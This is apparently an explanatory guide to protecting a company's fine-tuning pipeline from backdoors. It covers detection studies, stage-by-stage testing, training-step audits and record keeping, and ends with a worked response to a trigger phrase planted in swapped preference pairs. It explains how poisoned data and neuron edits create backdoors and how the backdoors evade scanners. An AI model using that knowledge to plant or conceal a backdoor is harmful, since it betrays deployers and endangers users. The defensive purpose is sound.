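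A company that can't find a backdoor might try to suppress it instead. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters, using activation steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal signals while it runs. A push based on six general questions, which Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoors, worked no better than a random one. A push based on the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't know the trigger. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models, and multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage to written answers. The experiment didn't test detection, so the same signals may still be useful for that.

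Because backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms may be false. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) studied backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a few of a model's neurons. Defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4 per cent of the altered checkpoints and 9.7 per cent of the clean ones. Suppose ten checkpoints in 1,000 are altered. The defences would flag about nine of them, along with 96 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. A checkpoint that passes has about a one in 1,000 chance of having been altered in this way, down from one in 100.

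The company can test how well a scanner works on its own pipeline by planting a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of the model. It trains the copy with its normal recipe and a few dozen poisoned records, then runs the scanner on it. If the scanner misses the backdoor, a clean result for the real assistant is only weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

An organisation that tunes its own model also has the training data, which the user of a downloaded model lacks. It can test phrases that recur in the untrusted records as candidate triggers, so the search doesn't depend on the model leaking memorised text. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this shortcut, which would still miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

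### Comparing every stage with the one before

Testing only the finished assistant can hide what happened along the way. The company should run the same tests on the trusted base model and on the output of every stage. Suppose some of the vendor's preference pairs concern harmful requests, and the tests give these invented results:

| Test | Trusted base | After stage one | After stage two | After stage three |
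|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 300 | 297 | 251 | 296 | 291 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 300 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Accounting score | 52 | 78 | 80 | 84 |

The finished assistant refuses almost as many harmful requests as the base model did. But it refused fewer after stage one, which shows that the public dataset weakened refusals and the preference pairs then restored them. The drop might be ordinary safety loss from fine-tuning, or it might come from poison that the preference training only suppressed, so the company would want to investigate the public dataset before release.

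The tests should all use the same prompts so that the company can compare results prompt by prompt. Suppose failures rise from three in 300 to nine in 300. If the original three still fail and six others now fail too, all six changes are for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur only 3 per cent of the time. If the original three now pass and nine others fail, the totals are the same, but nine changes are for the worse and three are for the better. Under the same assumption, a split at least that lopsided would occur 15 per cent of the time.

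A pass-or-fail test misses changes that nobody thought to grade. A behavioural-difference test compares two models' word probabilities instead:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The new model answers prompt *x* with *T* tokens, and both models then give a probability to each token *y*ₜ in that answer. *D* is the average, over the *T* tokens, of the natural log of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's. If the new model gives every token a probability of 0.8 and the old one gives it 0.1, *D* is about 2.1. The company can rank thousands of prompts by *D* and read the answers at the top of the list. Most of the large differences will be intended, such as better answers about sales tax, but a sharp change on a subject that the stage wasn't supposed to affect needs an explanation.

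A control run on trusted data helps separate suspicious changes from ordinary ones. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* uses a cleanly trained control to measure how poisoning affects general ability.

Researchers can also compare the models' internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for examining weights because tests based on internal signals need inputs that provoke the unusual behaviour, and a stand-in dataset may not contain any.

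Even a very sensitive comparison can depend on using prompts that contain the backdoor's trigger. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* (2026) describes a method that uses a second model and assumes little more than knowledge of the suspect model's base. It reports a z-score of +200 for one backdoor on prompts that contain the trigger, while ordinary values lie within about three of zero.

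The last tests should use the complete assistant that customers will use, with the adapter merged, the weights at their final numerical precision, and the real system prompt and tools. Clarke and colleagues' misaligned models behaved normally under an ordinary system prompt and badly under another, so testing the model alone could miss the problem.

### Checking that the trainer followed the recipe

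If the company hires a contractor to run a stage, it has to trust the contractor's account of what happened. *Proof-of-Training-Steps* (October 2025) describes how to check that account by rerunning selected training steps. The auditor takes the weights from before a step, applies the declared data and settings, and compares the result with the weights the trainer reported. The comparison needs a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

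Suppose the auditor re-runs 300 of a stage's 3,125 updates, chosen at random, and can recognise any altered one. If a dishonest contractor put 33 poisoned records into 33 different updates, the auditor would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the contractor put them all into three updates, the chance would be only 26 per cent.

This kind of check can expose a dishonest trainer, but it can't certify the data or expose a dishonest supplier. If the declared dataset was already poisoned, an honest contractor trains on it, the auditor's re-run produces the same poisoned update, and the two results match. The accounting company is in this situation with its public dataset.

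It also requires a lot of storage. To re-run one update, the auditor needs the weights from just before it, or has to repeat every update since the last saved checkpoint. If a company saves a checkpoint every 500 updates, the auditor might have to repeat 499 updates to reach the right one.

### Records that make a return possible

Zeng and colleagues recommend treating model weights like code by auditing them before deployment and monitoring later updates. For the accounting company, this means that every new weights file must pass the full set of tests before it goes into service, even if the change is only a small adapter. It also means keeping enough history to undo a change.

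For each stage, the company should keep:

- **The data:** the hash of every dataset file, the supplier of each record, and the order in which training used the records.
- **The configuration:** the learning rate, batch size, number of passes, filters, software versions and type of hardware.
- **The random seeds:** whether a backdoor forms can depend on the seed, as in *SilentCall*, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a problem without the original one.
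- **The checkpoints:** the starting weights, the chosen output and the validation scores that led to the choice.
- **The access log:** who read or changed the datasets, weights and signing keys, and when.

The company should sign each checkpoint it approves. A digital signature combines the file's hash with a private key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved exactly this file, but not that the model is free of backdoors, since the company could unknowingly sign a poisoned one. The people who run training shouldn't have access to the logs or keys, because someone who can replace a checkpoint, sign the replacement and edit the log can do so without leaving a trace.

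The company can keep storage affordable by saving the final weights from every stage and deleting most intermediate files after a release. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and they are enough to restart from the beginning of a stage. Resuming in the middle of a stage also requires the state of the training algorithm, which for AdamW typically adds 64 gigabytes.

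### A worked response to poison in stage two

Suppose that, a month after the assistant enters service, the company's staff rejudge a random sample of 200 of the vendor's preference pairs. Three have the preferred and rejected answers swapped, and all three came from one annotator, whom the vendor had also allowed to write prompts. The staff then read all 1,200 of that annotator's pairs and find 300 swapped, each with the same odd phrase in a harmful request. Those 300 pairs are 1.5 per cent of the 20,000, a rate that was enough to create a strong backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model.

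The company takes the assistant out of service and locks the relevant files and logs so that nobody overwrites the evidence. It could quickly go back to last month's release, but according to its records, that release used an earlier version of the same pairs. The company therefore has people handle support requests again for now.

Next it searches its records for every run that used the poisoned dataset. One other team had trained an internal tool on the same pairs, so that tool goes offline too. The validation set for stage two was a random part of the vendor's data, so swapped pairs may have influenced the choice of checkpoint. Poison with the same trigger in two stages is more effective than poison in one, so the staff also search the public instruction dataset and the customer logs for the phrase, but they don't find it.

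The company now knows the trigger, so it can measure the attack success rate directly. It gives 300 harmful requests to each saved model, with and without the phrase:

| Model | Complies with the phrase | Complies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted base | 2 | 2 |
| After stage one | 3 | 3 |
| After stage two | 278 | 5 |
| After stage three | 214 | 9 |

The backdoor appeared in stage two and mostly survived stage three. The staff also check whether the phrase changes the probability of harmful answers in the stage-one model, because an effect might be too small to change any replies. It doesn't, so the company can restart from stage one. If the phrase had raised the probability, the company would have gone back to the trusted base model and investigated the public dataset as well.

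The company verifies the hash and signature of the stage-one checkpoint. It then drops all 1,200 of the annotator's pairs, including the 300 swapped ones, because the annotator might have planted a second trigger that nobody has noticed. Its own staff judge a larger sample of the remaining 18,800 pairs, and it replaces the vendor's validation pairs with trusted ones. Then it repeats stage two with the new data.

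The company has to repeat stage three as well. The old adapter was trained to work with the poisoned weights, so its effect on the new stage-two model is uncertain, although it is a separate file and reusing it would save time. The past month's customer logs contain answers written by the backdoored assistant, so the company leaves them out of the new training data. It also searches them for the phrase to find out whether anyone used the backdoor and which customers were affected.

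The staff run the full set of tests on the new assistant after each stage. It refuses all 300 harmful requests that contain the trigger phrase, so its failure rate on such requests is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This time the bound covers the trigger, but only the one the company knows about. The staff also test other phrases that recur in the remaining pairs.

Before release, the company revokes its approval of the old checkpoints so that nobody deploys them or trains from them by mistake. It keeps one isolated copy of the poisoned assistant for testing its backdoor scanner.
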